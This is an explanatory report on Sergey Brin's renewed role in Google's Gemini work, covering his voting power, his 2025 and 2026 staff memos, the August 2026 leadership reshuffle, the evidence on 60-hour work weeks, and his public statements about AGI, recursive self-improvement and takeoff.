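# Sergey Brin's return to Google's AI work and his public views on AGI

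## How Brin came back to Google and what power he has there

Sergey Brin, a computer scientist, founded Google with Larry Page in September 1998. Google's parent company, Alphabet (2026), describes itself as a collection of companies, of which Google is the largest. Brin was Alphabet's president until 2019. He has held no executive post since then, but he sits on the board and holds a large block of votes. He nonetheless spends his working days on Gemini, Google's main family of AI models, and current and former employees describe him as one of the people who shape it.

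Gemini comes from Google DeepMind, the company's AI division. Google formed the division in 2023 by merging DeepMind, a London laboratory it had bought in 2014, with Google Brain, its laboratory in Mountain View, California, where Google has its headquarters. Google's main rivals in AI are OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude. All three companies talk about artificial general intelligence, or AGI, meaning AI that matches or surpasses people across most intellectual tasks. Speakers, including Brin, differ on how capable an AI must be to count as AGI, so the meaning of a claim about AGI depends on the speaker's definition.

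### From retirement to the Gemini team

Brin stepped back late in 2019, and Sundar Pichai, who already ran Google, became Alphabet's chief executive that December. Brin planned to sit in cafés and read physics books, but the pandemic closed the cafés about a month later. He later said in a talk at Stanford that he had felt himself "spiraling". He started going to the office again once Google reopened it. His fullest account of what happened next is in The Singju Post's *Transcript of Sergey Brin's Interview at All-In Live from Miami* (2025), which records his conversation on stage with the podcast's hosts on 20 May 2025. He says that a man from OpenAI, whom he names only as Dan, ran into him at a party and asked what he was doing during the "greatest transformative moment in computer science ever", and that he decided Dan was right.

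Sources differ slightly on when Brin returned. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Google Gemini boss describes working with founders Larry Page and Sergey Brin*, dates it to the reopening of Google's campus in 2023. Quiroz-Gutierrez, in *Google cofounder Sergey Brin said he was 'spiraling' before returning to work*, a Fortune article of December 2026, dates it to when Google was letting in only small numbers of staff, which suggests an earlier and more gradual return. Both agree that he was back in earnest by 2023.

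OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, catching Google off guard even though DeepMind and Google Brain had led AI research for years. Google rushed to release a competitor. By the start of 2023, Page and Brin were both helping to plan the company's AI strategy, and Brin had reportedly asked for access to Google's code. When the All-In hosts told him that his submissions had "freaked everybody out", Brin answered that he had mostly needed to add himself to a list to get access to things, plus a minor change here or there, "nothing that's going to win any awards". He wanted to run basic experiments and know what he was talking about.

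The Wall Street Journal published the first detailed account of his routine in July 2023. According to Li's summary, *Sergey Brin taking more active AI role at Google*, Brin was in the Mountain View offices three to four days a week, working with the researchers building Gemini. He discussed technical matters with them, organised weekly sessions on new AI research, and got involved in personnel matters such as hiring sought-after researchers. A person familiar with Pichai's thinking said the chief executive welcomed and had encouraged Brin's involvement.

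Google had announced Gemini two months before, in May 2023, and released the first version that December. A shortage of computing power led to both the project and the merger of the two laboratories. Demis Hassabis, the DeepMind co-founder who led the merged division, told Fortune that even Google did not have enough of it for two separate attempts to build one of the most capable models of the day. In *Gemini co-leads on project origins and what's next*, a conversation published by thetranscriptdesk, one of the project's technical leaders recalls concluding that it was "silly to fragment our efforts and our compute". The name Gemini, meaning "twins", refers to the two teams.

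Google's first Gemini paper, from December 2023, lists Brin as an author. By his own account, he started close to pre-training, the long and expensive first stage in which a model learns from enormous amounts of data, and later moved on to post-training, which teaches the raw model to reason and follow instructions. During his pre-training work he also ran what he calls "little baby experiments" of his own, partly for fun. Hassabis similarly said in February 2026 that Brin "has been in the weeds, programming", while Page has been involved in more strategic ways.

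### Votes and a seat on the board

Brin's formal power comes from his shares in Alphabet, which has three classes of stock. Class A and Class C shares both trade on the stock market, but Class A shares carry one vote each and Class C shares carry none. Class B shares carry ten votes each, do not trade, and belong almost entirely to insiders. According to *Alphabet's 2026 annual meeting* (2026), an analysis of the company's filings, Class B makes up 6.9 percent of all shares and 58.9 percent of all votes. On 6 April 2026, the cut-off date for voting at that year's meeting, Page held 27.4 percent of the votes and Brin 25.3 percent. BlackRock, the largest disclosed outside shareholder, held 2.5 percent.

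Brin holds about 3.6 billion of the 14.2 billion votes. If all of his votes come from Class B stock, they represent about 359 million shares, roughly 3 percent of all shares. He doesn't have a majority alone, but he and Page together hold 52.7 percent of the votes, enough to elect every director on the board that appoints the chief executive.

At the June 2026 meeting, a group of investors proposed ending this arrangement by moving Alphabet to one share, one vote within seven years. The board opposed the proposal, saying the present structure gives the company strategic flexibility, and the proposal failed with 31.1 percent support. Alphabet does not publish results by share class, so the analysis estimates the outside vote by assuming that all Class B shares were voted with the board and excluding them. By this estimate, 95.9 percent of the outside vote favoured the proposal. The same method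 puts outside support for Brin's re-election at 93.9 percent, so outside investors seem to object to the structure much more than to him.

Brin's board seat gives him less power than one might expect. Alphabet's *2026 Proxy Statement* (2026) classes him, Page and Pichai as directors who are not independent. Four of the board's five standing committees admit only independent directors, including the Risk and Compliance Committee, which Alphabet set up in October 2025. Brin sits on the fifth, the Executive Committee, with Page and Pichai. It held no meetings in 2025, while the full board held eight.

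### Chips, hires and a former kitchen

People at Google describe Brin as influencing decisions too routine for a board that meets eight times a year, such as which research team gets more chips next week. He seems to do this mostly by asking. The Information, in a profile written after June 2025, reports that when Brin wants chips allocated to a team, a researcher hired or an employee moved to another department, he messages one person, Koray Kavukcuoglu. Kavukcuoglu started DeepMind's deep learning team, became the division's chief technology officer and in 2025 also became Google's chief AI architect. The profile draws on interviews with nine current and former employees who had worked with him directly.

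Chips are scarce inside Google, so a founder's message about them matters. Google designs its own, called Tensor Processing Units, and has to divide them between training models, running its consumer products and serving its cloud customers. Cai's Reuters report of 12 August 2026, *Inside the Google executive moves that led to its big AI reshuffle*, cites two people who said that limited computing capacity and disagreements among Gemini's many project leaders had left critical areas such as coding short of resources. A single anonymous source told Cai that Brin had used the implicit power of a co-founder to steer resources toward particular areas, including recursive self-improvement, in which AI does the work that produces better AI. Google declined to answer Reuters' questions about Brin's recent involvement.

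In September 2026, Business Insider reported, based on interviews with eight current and former employees, that Brin's influence over Gemini had grown as Google faced rising pressure from OpenAI and Anthropic. Fischer (2026) summarises the report in Portuguese in *Fundador do Google retorna à empresa para tentar "salvar" o Gemini*, writing that Brin works from a former microkitchen, a small office snack area, in a Mountain View building called Gradient Canopy. Kavukcuoglu and other important members of the Gemini team have desks in the same space, and the groups working on Gemini's programming abilities sit nearby. Quiroz-Gutierrez, summarising the same report, attributes Brin's influence partly to his ability to get past the bureaucracy of a company of about 200,000 people and obtain vital resources. Both summaries rely on the same interviews, so they should count as one source.

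Brin plays down his role. At an event for AI researchers in June 2026, someone asked him how he divided the work with Hassabis and Kavukcuoglu. *Google shifts AI power to California in race against Anthropic, OpenAI* (2026), a Bloomberg story in The Straits Times, quotes his reply. "I poke and prod him and the team," Brin said of Kavukcuoglu, admitting that he was "a little bit disruptive" at times. "But Koray actually organizes the groups and has them deliver stuff." In a question session that month, transcribed as *Where Frontier AI Is Headed* (2026), the host credited Brin's return for Gemini's recovery, which Brin called "a little bit exaggerated".

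Brin may be playing down his influence, but his account and the employees' account describe much the same process, in which he asks for something and a manager gives the order. His requests carry weight because of who he is and because everyone involved knows about his voting power.

### The fight over a coding tool

At the All-In event in May 2025, after one of the hosts asked what AI was doing for programmers at Google, Brin told a story that shows how his power there works from his perspective.

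Google kept an internal list of the tools its engineers could and could not use for coding, and Gemini, its own model, was on the "no list". Brin said the reasons "boggled my mind". As far as he could tell, somebody had put the rule on an internal web page for some historical reason, and nobody would have enforced it anyway. He had "a big fight" with the people responsible for the page but could not persuade them. He recalled telling his superior, "I can't deal with these people. You need to deal with this." His superior supported him, and the rule was removed after what Brin called "a shocking period of time". Google then began trying every coding tool it could, including outside products such as Cursor, to see which made people more productive.

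The superior's identity is not quite certain. The Singju Post's version of the remarks has "her" at that point, while another published version has "Sundar", which would mean Pichai.

The hosts found this very funny. They reminded Brin of his super-voting shares and told him it was still his company. Brin held a quarter of Alphabet's votes, but he either had no authority to overrule the people who maintained the web page that had blocked him or chose not to act as if he did. He could, however, go directly to someone who had that authority, and that person listened. An ordinary engineer with the same complaint would probably have waited longer or given up.

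The story warrants caution because Brin is its only source, he told it for laughs, and no account from the other side of the argument has surfaced. But it does concern coding, one of the areas where Gemini trailed its rivals in 2026 and the main subject of the memo Brin sent to staff that April.

### The August 2026 reshuffle

On 5 August 2026 Google changed the leadership of its AI division. Pichai and Hassabis announced the change together on the company's blog, in *The next chapter of our AI momentum* (2026). Kavukcuoglu took over the day-to-day running of Google DeepMind from Hassabis, who became its chair and Alphabet's chief scientist. Jeff Dean and Oriol Vinyals, the two original technical co-leads of Gemini, left to found a startup. Google's stock fell 4 percent that day.

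Constantin (2026) relays Google's account of the change in *Google moved its AI power to California. Kavukcuoglu now holds it*. By that account, Hassabis had been moving away from daily management for a year, had never loved being a technology executive, and chose to spend his time on science. At a meeting on 6 August, he and Kavukcuoglu told staff that everyday work would stay the same.

The seven people who spoke to Cai describe more strain. Google had caught up with its leading competitors in November 2025 with Gemini 3 and briefly overtaken them, but it fell behind again as Anthropic and OpenAI released new models. By August it had delayed its next flagship model by two months because internal tests showed that it trailed in coding and other areas. Some teams learned that they would move out of DeepMind and into Google's corporate structure. Researchers worried about losing the freedom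 to pursue projects unrelated to training Gemini.

The two accounts of the handover differ less than they appear to. Five of Cai's sources said that Kavukcuoglu had already been overseeing model development for more than a year, and two said that Hassabis had begun passing the management of Gemini to his deputies soon after the project began in 2023. The August announcement formalized an arrangement that was mostly in place. Neither account makes clear how much Hassabis wanted it.

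The only evidence of Brin's part is one sentence by Cai. He writes that Kavukcuoglu became the central figure in Gemini's direction in the months after his 2025 promotion, while other DeepMind leaders lost influence, and that, according to one source, Kavukcuoglu had Brin's backing. This describes Kavukcuoglu's rise over many months and does not establish that Brin picked him for the top job, let alone pushed Hassabis out.

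Brin has no formal role in the new structure. Kavukcuoglu, who used to report to both Hassabis and Pichai, now reports only to Pichai. A Google spokesperson told Reuters that Kavukcuoglu would have the final say on major decisions for DeepMind. But the change probably suits Brin, whether or not he asked for it, because he already messaged Kavukcuoglu about chips and hires, and Kavukcuoglu now runs the division.

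The move to California has also put most of the people who steer Gemini on the same site as Brin. Kavukcuoglu relocated from London to Mountain View, in 2025 according to Cai and in 2026 according to The Straits Times. Sebastian Borgeaud, who heads an important coding effort, made the same move, while Hassabis stays in London. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that having researchers on two continents had complicated decisions and frustrated staff on both, so Google had reasons for the change unrelated to Brin.

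Gemini's position improved in the autumn. Google began releasing Gemini 4 around the start of October 2026, and Oreskovic (2026) covered it in *Google's journey back to the AI frontier* by 2 October. In late October, the most capable version, Gemini 4 Carbon, ranked first on the index of Artificial Analysis, an independent testing firm, though only selected users could try the model. The lead was short, and when Google released another version, Neon, on 18 November, the firm ranked it third, behind models from Anthropic and OpenAI. By December 2026, Google was back among the leaders but not clearly ahead. The new management can take only part of the credit, since Google was already testing its delayed flagship before Kavukcuoglu took over.

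## What Brin told staff in the memos of February 2025 and April 2026

Two of Brin's messages to Google's AI staff have reached the press. He sent the first to the people working on Gemini on 26 February 2025. Techmeme's *Sergey Brin says Google could reach AGI if employees worked harder* credits the scoop to Nico Grant of The New York Times. The full text appeared a day after Grant's report in The Verge's *Google’s cofounder tells AI staff to stop ‘building nanny products’*. No outlet has printed the full April 2026 memo. The Information quoted a few sentences and paraphrased others, and other outlets have relied on its report, so outsiders can't tell what surrounded the quoted lines.

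### The nine points of February 2025

Brin began by noting that Gemini and Google DeepMind were two years old. He wrote that competition had grown and that "the final race to AGI is afoot". He said Google had what it needed to win but would have to "turbocharge" its efforts. He then made nine short points about code, productivity, location, organization, simplicity, excellence, speed, small-scale tests and "no punting".

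He put code first because of his theory of how AGI will arrive, discussed below. The next three points concern people. Under productivity, he recommended a 60-hour week. Under location, he recommended being in the office "at least every week day" because he thinks people communicate far better in person than by video. He also asked for fewer reporting lines across countries, cities and buildings. Under organization, he asked for clear responsibilities and for groups that share their managers and technical leaders. Google partly did this in August 2026, when it put the division under a manager based in Mountain View.

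For the sake of simplicity, Brin told staff to adapt models to tasks by prompting alone wherever that works. Prompting means giving a model written instructions. The alternative is to post-train a separate version, which changes the model's weights (its internal numbers) and gives engineers one more version to test and maintain.

Brin named LoRA, or low-rank adaptation, as an example of needless complexity. With LoRA, engineers leave a model's original weights alone and train a small add-on. For a table of 4,000 by 4,000 weights, or 16 million numbers, they might train two thin tables of 32,000 numbers each, multiply them together and add the result to the original. This saves a great deal of memory, but the add-on fits only the model it was trained for, so engineers usually have to retrain it when a new model comes out. Brin's ideal was "one recipe and one model" that staff could prompt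 for different uses.

Under excellence, he asked that everything work well, including evals (the tests researchers use to measure a model) and even dashboards and the messages in internal tools. Under speed, he complained about waiting 20 minutes to run a bit of Python on Borg, Google's system for assigning computing jobs to machines in its data centres. At that pace, someone who needs each result before trying the next idea gets three attempts an hour.

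Brin also wanted researchers to test many ideas on small models first, then on larger ones. He hoped to see each idea's advantage grow with model size. An idea whose benefit shrinks as models grow is probably not worth an expensive training run. He thought working only at large scale led people into minor tweaks, "overfitting to evals" and "checkpoint sniping". Overfitting means tuning a model to particular tests until its scores no longer reflect its general ability. A checkpoint is a copy of the model saved during training, and scores vary between copies partly by chance. By sniping, Brin probably meant picking the copy that happens to score best and treating its score as progress.

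His last point was "no punting". He used "punt" to mean a product declining or dodging a request it could have answered. He wrote that Google's products were "overrun with filters and punts of various kinds" and that the company could not "keep building nanny products". He did not say which filters he meant, and people disagree about whether he was also calling for weaker protection against severe harm.

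### The 60-hour week

The advice on hours drew most of the attention. Brin offered it as his own experience and cited no data. He also warned that people who work "a lot more" than 60 hours can burn out or lose creativity. Ma (2025), citing the Times report in *Sergey Brin told Google’s AI staff that working 60 hours a week*, notes that the memo did not change Google's official policy, which required at least three days a week in the office.

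Brin recommended 60-hour weeks rather than requiring them, but he put some pressure on staff to comply. He wrote that a small number of people "put in the bare minimum to get by", and called them unproductive and "highly demoralizing to everyone else". Staff had reason to take his advice seriously, because he can get a researcher moved to another department by sending a message. Wilkins called it a "heavy-handed suggestion" in *Google Cofounder Exhorts Employees to Work 60-Hour Weeks to Create AI*, particularly at a company that critics accused of unfair performance reviews.

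Some employees told The Verge it was ironic to hear about 12-hour days from a founder who had retired in 2019, just before the AI boom. Wilkins's main complaint was that Brin wanted people to work longer on technology meant to replace them. He also argued that AI progress was slowing, which turned out to be wrong, but his complaint about the workers does not depend on that claim.

*The Productivity of Working Hours*, by the Stanford economist John Pencavel (2014), examines whether 60 hours a week is a sweet spot, using records from British munitions factories in the First World War. Investigators had tracked four groups of workers in a large factory in the Midlands, mostly during 1916. The groups were 100 women, another 40 women, 56 men, who had the heaviest jobs, and 15 teenage boys. Their records gave Pencavel 122 weekly observations, with average hours ranging from 24 to 72.5 a week. Most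 of the workers earned piece rates, so the factories had good records of what they produced.

Pencavel fitted curves relating weekly output to weekly hours, allowing the relationship to change at 49 hours. Below 49, output rose in proportion to hours. From 49 upward, output rose only about 0.17 percent for each 1 percent increase in hours, and his fitted curve peaks at about 63 hours. Output at 70 hours was about the same as at 56.

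This supports Brin's figure of 60 hours only if productivity means total output, which peaks at 63. The last hours before that peak add very little. By Pencavel's coefficients, an extra hour at 60 hours a week adds about a fifth as much as an extra hour below 49, and the 11 hours between 49 and 60 produce about as much as six or seven ordinary hours. Output per hour, the usual meaning of productivity, is highest at 49. An employer who wants the most total output from each worker, regardless of the effect on the worker, might choose about 60 hours, but anyone who cares about output per hour would choose fewer.

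Pencavel also found that, in weeks of equal length, output was about 10 percent lower when the workers had no Sunday off. His estimates imply that they produced slightly more in 48 hours over six days than in 70 hours over seven. Brin's 60 hours could fit into five long days, which would avoid this loss, although "at least every week day" also allows for weekend work.

Pencavel wrote that the threshold may be higher or lower for other workers, and that a reader used to large datasets might find his numbers almost anecdotal. In a second dataset, of 43 women doing heavy shell work, output rose roughly in line with hours throughout, though most of the women worked fewer than 49 hours a week. The records leave out people who were too sick to come in, so they may understate the damage done by long weeks. Wartime workers may also have pushed through fatigue that would have slowed them in peacetime.

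More recently, Collewet and Sauermann (2017) studied 332 part-time agents at a Dutch call centre. According to Soon's *Does an extra hour of work produce an extra hour of output*, a summary from a company that sells scheduling software, 1 percent more hours was associated with about 0.9 percent more calls handled, with no threshold. But the longest week in the study was 43 hours, so the data cannot be used to test Brin's number.

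None of this research measured AI researchers, whose work differs from shell-making in ways that could make their best number of hours higher or lower. They may enjoy the work more and tire less quickly. But a tired researcher can make a mistake that wastes days of scarce computing time, or miss an idea that would have made the experiment unnecessary. The research on errors may therefore be more relevant than the research on output. Pencavel cites a study in which hospital nurses made more errors on shifts longer than 12 hours and in weeks longer than 40 hours. Nursing is also a different job, but a 60-hour week over five days means 12-hour shifts.

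Another difficulty is that Brin was recommending a way of working for a long race, while Pencavel's first study mostly compares single weeks. Pencavel (2016) returned to the munitions workers in *Recovery from work and the productivity of working hours* to examine how one week affects the next. He hypothesized that a long week leaves people too little time to recover, so their later work suffers.

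One DeepMind engineer described something like this in August 2026. In *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling* (Nolan, 2026), the engineer recalled working 60-hour weeks "for quite a long time" and said that constantly telling people to do so usually doesn't work well because they burn out. The same engineer praised Brin as "incredibly hands-on". This is one anonymous account, and the engineer blamed the race to catch up and did not mention the memo. Still, burnout in this account seems to start at 60 hours a week, well below the level Brin expected.

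The evidence gives some support to Brin's figure of 60 hours a week as a short-term ceiling on useful work, but little support to it as a normal week for years. Nobody has shown that 60 hours is the best number for research.

### Why code comes first

In the memo, Brin connected long hours with winning the race, but he wrote that "AGI will happen with takeoff, when the AI improves itself." Takeoff means a rapid rise in AI capability driven by AI doing the work that produces better AI. Techmeme's headline makes it sound as if Brin expected AGI to come from harder work.

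Brin argued that AGI will come through takeoff, which requires AI that improves AI. At first this will probably happen "with a lot of human help", so the useful AI in the near term is one that makes human AI researchers faster. His argument assumes, though he did not say so, that much of their work is writing and running code. The AI's coding ability therefore matters most. It has to be good at Google's own code in particular, which he called "1p" (first-party) code, because that is what Google's researchers work in. He concluded that Google's staff should become the most efficient coders and AI scientists in the world by using Google's own AI.

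The final step is sound but limited. Google's internal code looks very different from the public code that developers normally use to train coding models, so a model could do well on public tests and still struggle inside Google. The first step is much weaker, because Brin gave no reason for his claim that AGI will come through takeoff. AGI could also arrive through steady progress led by people, with AI as one tool among many. Coding would then still be valuable, but it would not deserve the same priority over everything else.

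The middle of the argument has a different weakness, which simple arithmetic shows. Suppose AI makes a share *p* of the work of building a better model *s* times as fast. If the whole job used to take one unit of time, it now takes 1 − *p* for the untouched part plus *p*/*s* for the faster part, so it goes 1/(1 − *p* + *p*/*s*) times as fast. This is Amdahl's law. The figures in this table are illustrations, not measurements of Google.

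| Share of the work that AI speeds up | Speed-up of that share | Speed-up of the whole job |
|---|---|---|
| 50 percent | 10 times | about 1.8 times |
| 50 percent | unlimited | 2 times |
| 90 percent | 10 times | about 5.3 times |
| 90 percent | unlimited | 10 times |

If coding makes up half the work, even an AI that codes instantly can only double the pace. The rest of the work includes choosing what to try, waiting for training runs to finish and interpreting the results. Raising AI's share of the work from half to nine tenths would help far more than making coding even faster. Better coding is probably a good place to start, but it cannot produce a large speed-up unless AI also takes over much of the other work or coding makes up nearly all of the job.

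A takeoff would also require more than a one-time speedup. If AI made Google's work 1.8 times as fast and the speed then stayed constant, a model that used to take six months would take a little over three, and so would the next one. For a takeoff, each new model has to speed up work on the next by more than the previous model did, and the growing speedup has to outpace any rise in the difficulty of finding improvements. Brin did not discuss either condition in the memo. His argument explains why Google should want an excellent coding model, but not why having one would lead to AGI.

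### The April 2026 memo and the coding team

One of the engineers who spoke to Nolan said that Google failed to prioritise Gemini's coding abilities in the summer of 2025, months after the memo's first point had told staff that code mattered most. The company was focused on protecting its search traffic and beating OpenAI at chat. Brin's influence evidently had limits, or perhaps he did not press the point hard enough.

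In January 2026 Boris Cherny, the head of Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code, said that AI wrote "pretty much 100%" of the company's code. In February Google's finance chief, Anat Ashkenazi, put Google's figure at about 50 percent. McNamee puts the two figures side by side in *Google launches strike team to improve AI coding models*. They show how widely each company used AI, but they can't be used as the *p* in the formula above, because writing code is only part of building a model and AI may write the easiest parts.

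Brin made the same argument more urgently in the April memo. The Decoder's *Google builds elite team to close the coding gap with Anthropic* quotes him as saying that Google must "urgently bridge the gap in agentic execution" and make its models "primary developers" of code. Agentic execution means carrying out a long task independently, such as reading files, writing code, running it and fixing what fails. Wallstreetcn's *Anthropic Closes In* (2026) gives a different wording of the passage, which looks like a translation back into English.

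Brin's tone toward staff also hardened between the two memos. In 2025 he urged them to use Google's own AI. In April 2026 he wrote that "every Gemini engineer must be forced to use internal agents" for complex, multi-step tasks, according to The Verge's *Sergey Brin said Google needs to catch up to Anthropic on AI*, which took the line from The Information.

Brin also filled part of the gap in his earlier argument by telling employees, according to The Decoder, that better coding was a step toward AI that can improve itself. A strong coding agent, combined with AI that can handle mathematics and run experiments, could eventually automate much of what AI researchers and engineers do. In the formula, this would raise the share of the work that AI speeds up. But the plan also becomes harder to carry out, because AI would have to be good at research as well as programming.

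Google had meanwhile formed a "strike team" of researchers and engineers to improve Gemini's coding. Three sources told The Information that it was led by Sebastian Borgeaud, who had previously run pre-training for Google's models. Some reports wrongly say that Brin led it. McNamee notes that only one source said Brin and Kavukcuoglu were directly involved. Wallstreetcn opens by claiming that Brin assembled the team himself, but then names Borgeaud as its leader.

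The team worked on long tasks such as writing new software from scratch, where a model has to read many files and work out what the user wants. Google also began relying more on models trained on its internal code. It cannot release these models publicly, but it can use them to build better ones for release. This is very close to what Brin had asked for in 2025, when he wrote that the AI had to work on Google's own code.

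To get people to use the tools, Google tracked how much each team used Jetski, its internal coding tool, and ranked the teams. Some teams outside DeepMind made AI training compulsory for their engineers. A Google spokesperson told The Information that the internal tools had seen "significant adoption" and had greatly accelerated the company's model development. But ranking teams by use can encourage people to run an agent even when it doesn't help, so high adoption is weak evidence of faster work.

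Brin also spoke to hundreds of employees at a town hall in April and urged DeepMind to move faster, a person familiar with his remarks told Cai. Anthropic had just pulled ahead with a preview of its Claude Mythos model. No transcript has appeared, and it is unclear how closely the speech followed the memo.

The coding team did not catch up quickly. The Information reported that within months Google was reorganizing the short-term group and making it permanent. Its job now included changing how Google trained its models, to make them better at coding and other office work such as making presentations. In August a Google spokesperson acknowledged to Nolan that the company still needed to improve in coding and agentic abilities.

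### Resources for recursive self-improvement

If an anonymous source who spoke to Cai is right, Brin has backed his theory by steering resources toward recursive self-improvement. The same person said that for several months Brin had been telling important staff that they needed to catch up with the frontier. Business Insider has since reported much the same, according to 凤凰网's *布林谈Gemini 4* (2026), a Chinese article based on its coverage. The two outlets may have spoken to some of the same people. Neither account gives the number of chips or researchers he moved.

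According to the same Chinese article, Google has at least put someone, Vihan Jain, in charge of recursive self-improvement for Gemini. In October 2026 Jain wrote that post-training teams had gone from asking for chips to asking for permission to use more of Argon, one of the new Gemini 4 models. If that is typical, Google's researchers now treat access to a strong model as a scarce resource, like chips.

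That month, in a discussion of how Google built Argon, Brin said the company was starting on the loop of recursive self-improvement. He said its researchers and models were already working together on the next version, and cited the smaller Flash models that Google had released before Gemini 4 as evidence. In November, Kavukcuoglu went further in an interview covered in The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026), calling recursive self-improvement a major factor in the division's growing capabilities.

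Whether these statements mean that takeoff has begun depends on the definition. Cai describes recursive self-improvement as the point at which the technology can improve without human intervention. Kavukcuoglu was talking about AI that helps scientists design, train and debug its successors. Google is clearly using AI in this way. It had not reached the point Cai describes by October, when it said in its safety report on Argon that agents wrote most of its production code but people still had to review every change. Brin allowed for a stage like this in his 2025 memo, with the AI improving itself "with a lot of human help".

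## What Brin says in public about AGI and its risks

Brin rarely gives prepared speeches about AI. Most of his public remarks since 2023 come from question-and-answer sessions, where he answers without preparation, jokes a lot and often says he is guessing. A single remark is therefore weak evidence of a settled view, but he has repeated several points over the years.

### Why he works on AI now

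In August 2023 Brin spoke at a hackathon at AGI House, a mansion near San Francisco where AI founders live and work. Asked why he had gone back to Google, he said he had never seen such a revolutionary time in computer science and "didn't want to miss out", according to an attendee's recording quoted in Heath's *Why Google's co-founder left retirement to work on AI*.

Brin gave the same reason at Google's I/O developer conference in May 2025, in a conversation with Demis Hassabis. In the host's edited text, *Demis Hassabis and Sergey Brin on AI Scaling, AGI Timeline, Robotics* (Kantrowitz, 2025), Brin says that computer scientists "should not be retired right now". He said the race with other companies was not why he came back. But he added that "we fully intend that Gemini will be the very first AGI", according to The Singju Post's transcript.

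Brin was more regretful at Stanford in December 2025. Google's researchers had published the transformer, the neural-network design behind today's language models, about eight years earlier. In the transcript of Stanford eCorner's *Google Origins and AI Futures* (2025), Brin said Google "for sure messed up" by not taking its own invention seriously. He said it invested too little in computing power and was "too scared to bring it to people because chatbots say dumb things". He called OpenAI's decision to go ahead "a super smart insight". Google's fear had some basis. Gemini's image generator embarrassed the company in early 2024, and Brin acknowledged the failure that March.

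This history helps explain Brin's impatience. Google's caution did not keep chatbots away from the public, and it gave OpenAI the lead. But Brin was describing a fear of silly answers, so the episode is little evidence of how careful a company should be with a system that could cause severe harm.

### When AGI arrives and who builds it

At I/O, Kantrowitz asked Brin and Hassabis whether AGI would arrive before or after 2030. Brin complained that the question put it "on that fine line", then said before 2030. Hassabis said just after. Brin joked that Hassabis would have to deliver it, and Hassabis told him to "stop sandbagging".

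The two answers could be only months apart, and neither man gave a probability. Earlier in the conversation, Hassabis had mentioned "a five to 10 year time scale", or 2030 to 2035, which is a wider range than his quick answer suggests.

Brin and Hassabis may also have meant different things by AGI when they predicted its arrival. Hassabis distinguished AGI from what he called typical human intelligence, meaning what perhaps 90 percent of people can do. He wanted an AGI to be able to do everything human brains have done, including the work of Einstein, Mozart and Marie Curie. He also wanted it to be consistent. He said anyone could find an obvious flaw in the chatbots of 2025 within minutes, but a team of experts should need a couple of months to find one in an AGI.

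Brin did not define AGI that day, but he did a year later, on 3 June 2026, when he took questions at AGI House again. He said he thinks of AGI as the idea that "the AI can actually improve itself", according to Search Engine Journal's *Google’s Sergey Brin Sees A Path To AGI But Not Beyond It*. He said other people mean an AI that can do anything a person can do, and that "probably those people are more correct". He added that their definition requires an AI to understand and act in the physical world.

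Brin's definition of AGI, an AI that can improve itself, is easier to meet than the broader one, an AI that can do anything a person can do. An AI that met the broader definition could do AI research and so improve itself, but an AI might get very good at improving its own training and still be unable to repair a sink. So AGI in Brin's sense should arrive no later than AGI in the broader sense, and probably earlier. If he already had this meaning in mind in May 2025, he and Hassabis may not have disagreed about the pace of progress.

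In his February 2025 memo, Brin described self-improvement as the route to AGI. If AGI means self-improvement, as in his definition, that claim becomes true by definition and is no longer a prediction about when AI will match people at other work.

News coverage blurred these differences. Axios' *Google leaders see AGI arriving around 2030* (2025) reported the two men's dates alongside a common definition of AGI that neither man uses: AI that matches or surpasses most human capabilities.

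Brin supposed that one company, country or other entity would reach AGI first, but he added that AGI is "a kind of a spectrum", so several developers might reach roughly that level together. He also said that when one company makes an advance, the others tend to follow quickly, which he called "a constant leapfrog". Brin did not address safety in his answer, but Hassabis, who agreed that some organizations would probably be first, said it was important for those first systems to be reliable and safe.

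### What it will take

Brin thinks better algorithms matter more to progress in AI than bigger data centres, which many people expect to be the main driver. At least twice, he has used the example of the n-body problem, the task of working out how a set of objects, such as stars, move under each other's gravity. A direct calculation for a million stars needs the pull between every pair, about 500 billion pairs at each step. Better methods treat a distant cluster as a single object, which cuts the work to very roughly 20 million operations, about 25,000 times less for the same machine. Brin argued that such advances outpaced the enormous growth in computing power over the same decades.

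At I/O, Brin guessed that algorithmic progress would matter more than scaling in AI's future. At Stanford he went further, saying that it had already outpaced scaling "over the last decade or something". He compared computing power to dessert, which comes after the main course and vegetables of algorithmic work.

He gave no figures for language models, and an analogy with gravity can't provide them. His one example with a figure came from games. DeepMind's Go programs played much better when they could search through possible moves first, and Brin recalled that matching this by training alone would have taken about 5,000 times as much training. Hassabis put the gain at more than 600 points on the Elo scale used to rank players, a gap at which the stronger side should win about 97 percent of games. But search also uses computing power during play. The effects of better algorithms and more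 chips are hard to separate in practice, and researchers usually need chips to find out which algorithms work. Brin's own account of the transformer fits this, since he says Google had the algorithm but failed to scale it.

Brin has been fairly consistent in seeing AI move toward one general model, although specialized models may be a little faster and cheaper. At the All-In event in May 2025, he recalled that researchers once used one kind of network for images and another for text and speech. Nearly all of this work has moved to transformers, and increasingly to a single model. According to The Singju Post, he said specialized models are still a good way to experiment because a team can pursue one target without handling every language and medium at once. Google can usually then build what it learned into the general model.

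In June 2026, Brin said in the session transcribed as *Where Frontier AI Is Headed* that Gemini's main models could match the best systems in mathematics, though protein folding still needed its own model. He said he would not have predicted this convergence, and partly attributed it to transfer, in which training for one skill improves another. Training a model to code can help it reason about mathematics, and learning to process images may help it solve geometry problems written in words.

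An audience member asked whether transformers would be enough for AGI. Brin guessed that "something close to that" could be, but noted that the design had already changed a lot. Many current models, for example, are mixtures of experts, which use only some of their parts for each piece of text. Hassabis had said a year earlier that AGI might need one or two more breakthroughs. The two views are compatible if a large enough change to the transformer counts as a breakthrough.

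Someone else asked what comes after AGI. Brin treated this as a question about the next big industry. He listed the web, search and mobile phones, and said that anyone who could answer would "have a fantastic company on your hands". He had no answer himself, and Search Engine Journal took his reply as an admission that he could not see past AGI. He came closer to the larger question of what AGI might lead to when he said at I/O that nobody really knew what the world would look like in ten years, and at Stanford that nobody knew whether intelligence has a ceiling.

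Brin thinks mathematics sets some limits on AI. At AGI House he took superintelligence to mean being smarter than humans, and rejected a suggestion that it meant solving NP-complete problems, such as finding the shortest route through a long list of cities. Most computer scientists believe that no fast method can reliably solve these problems, and if they are right, Brin said, a very smart AI could not do it either. This limit would not prevent an AI from outdoing people at everything they do.

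### What he says about risk

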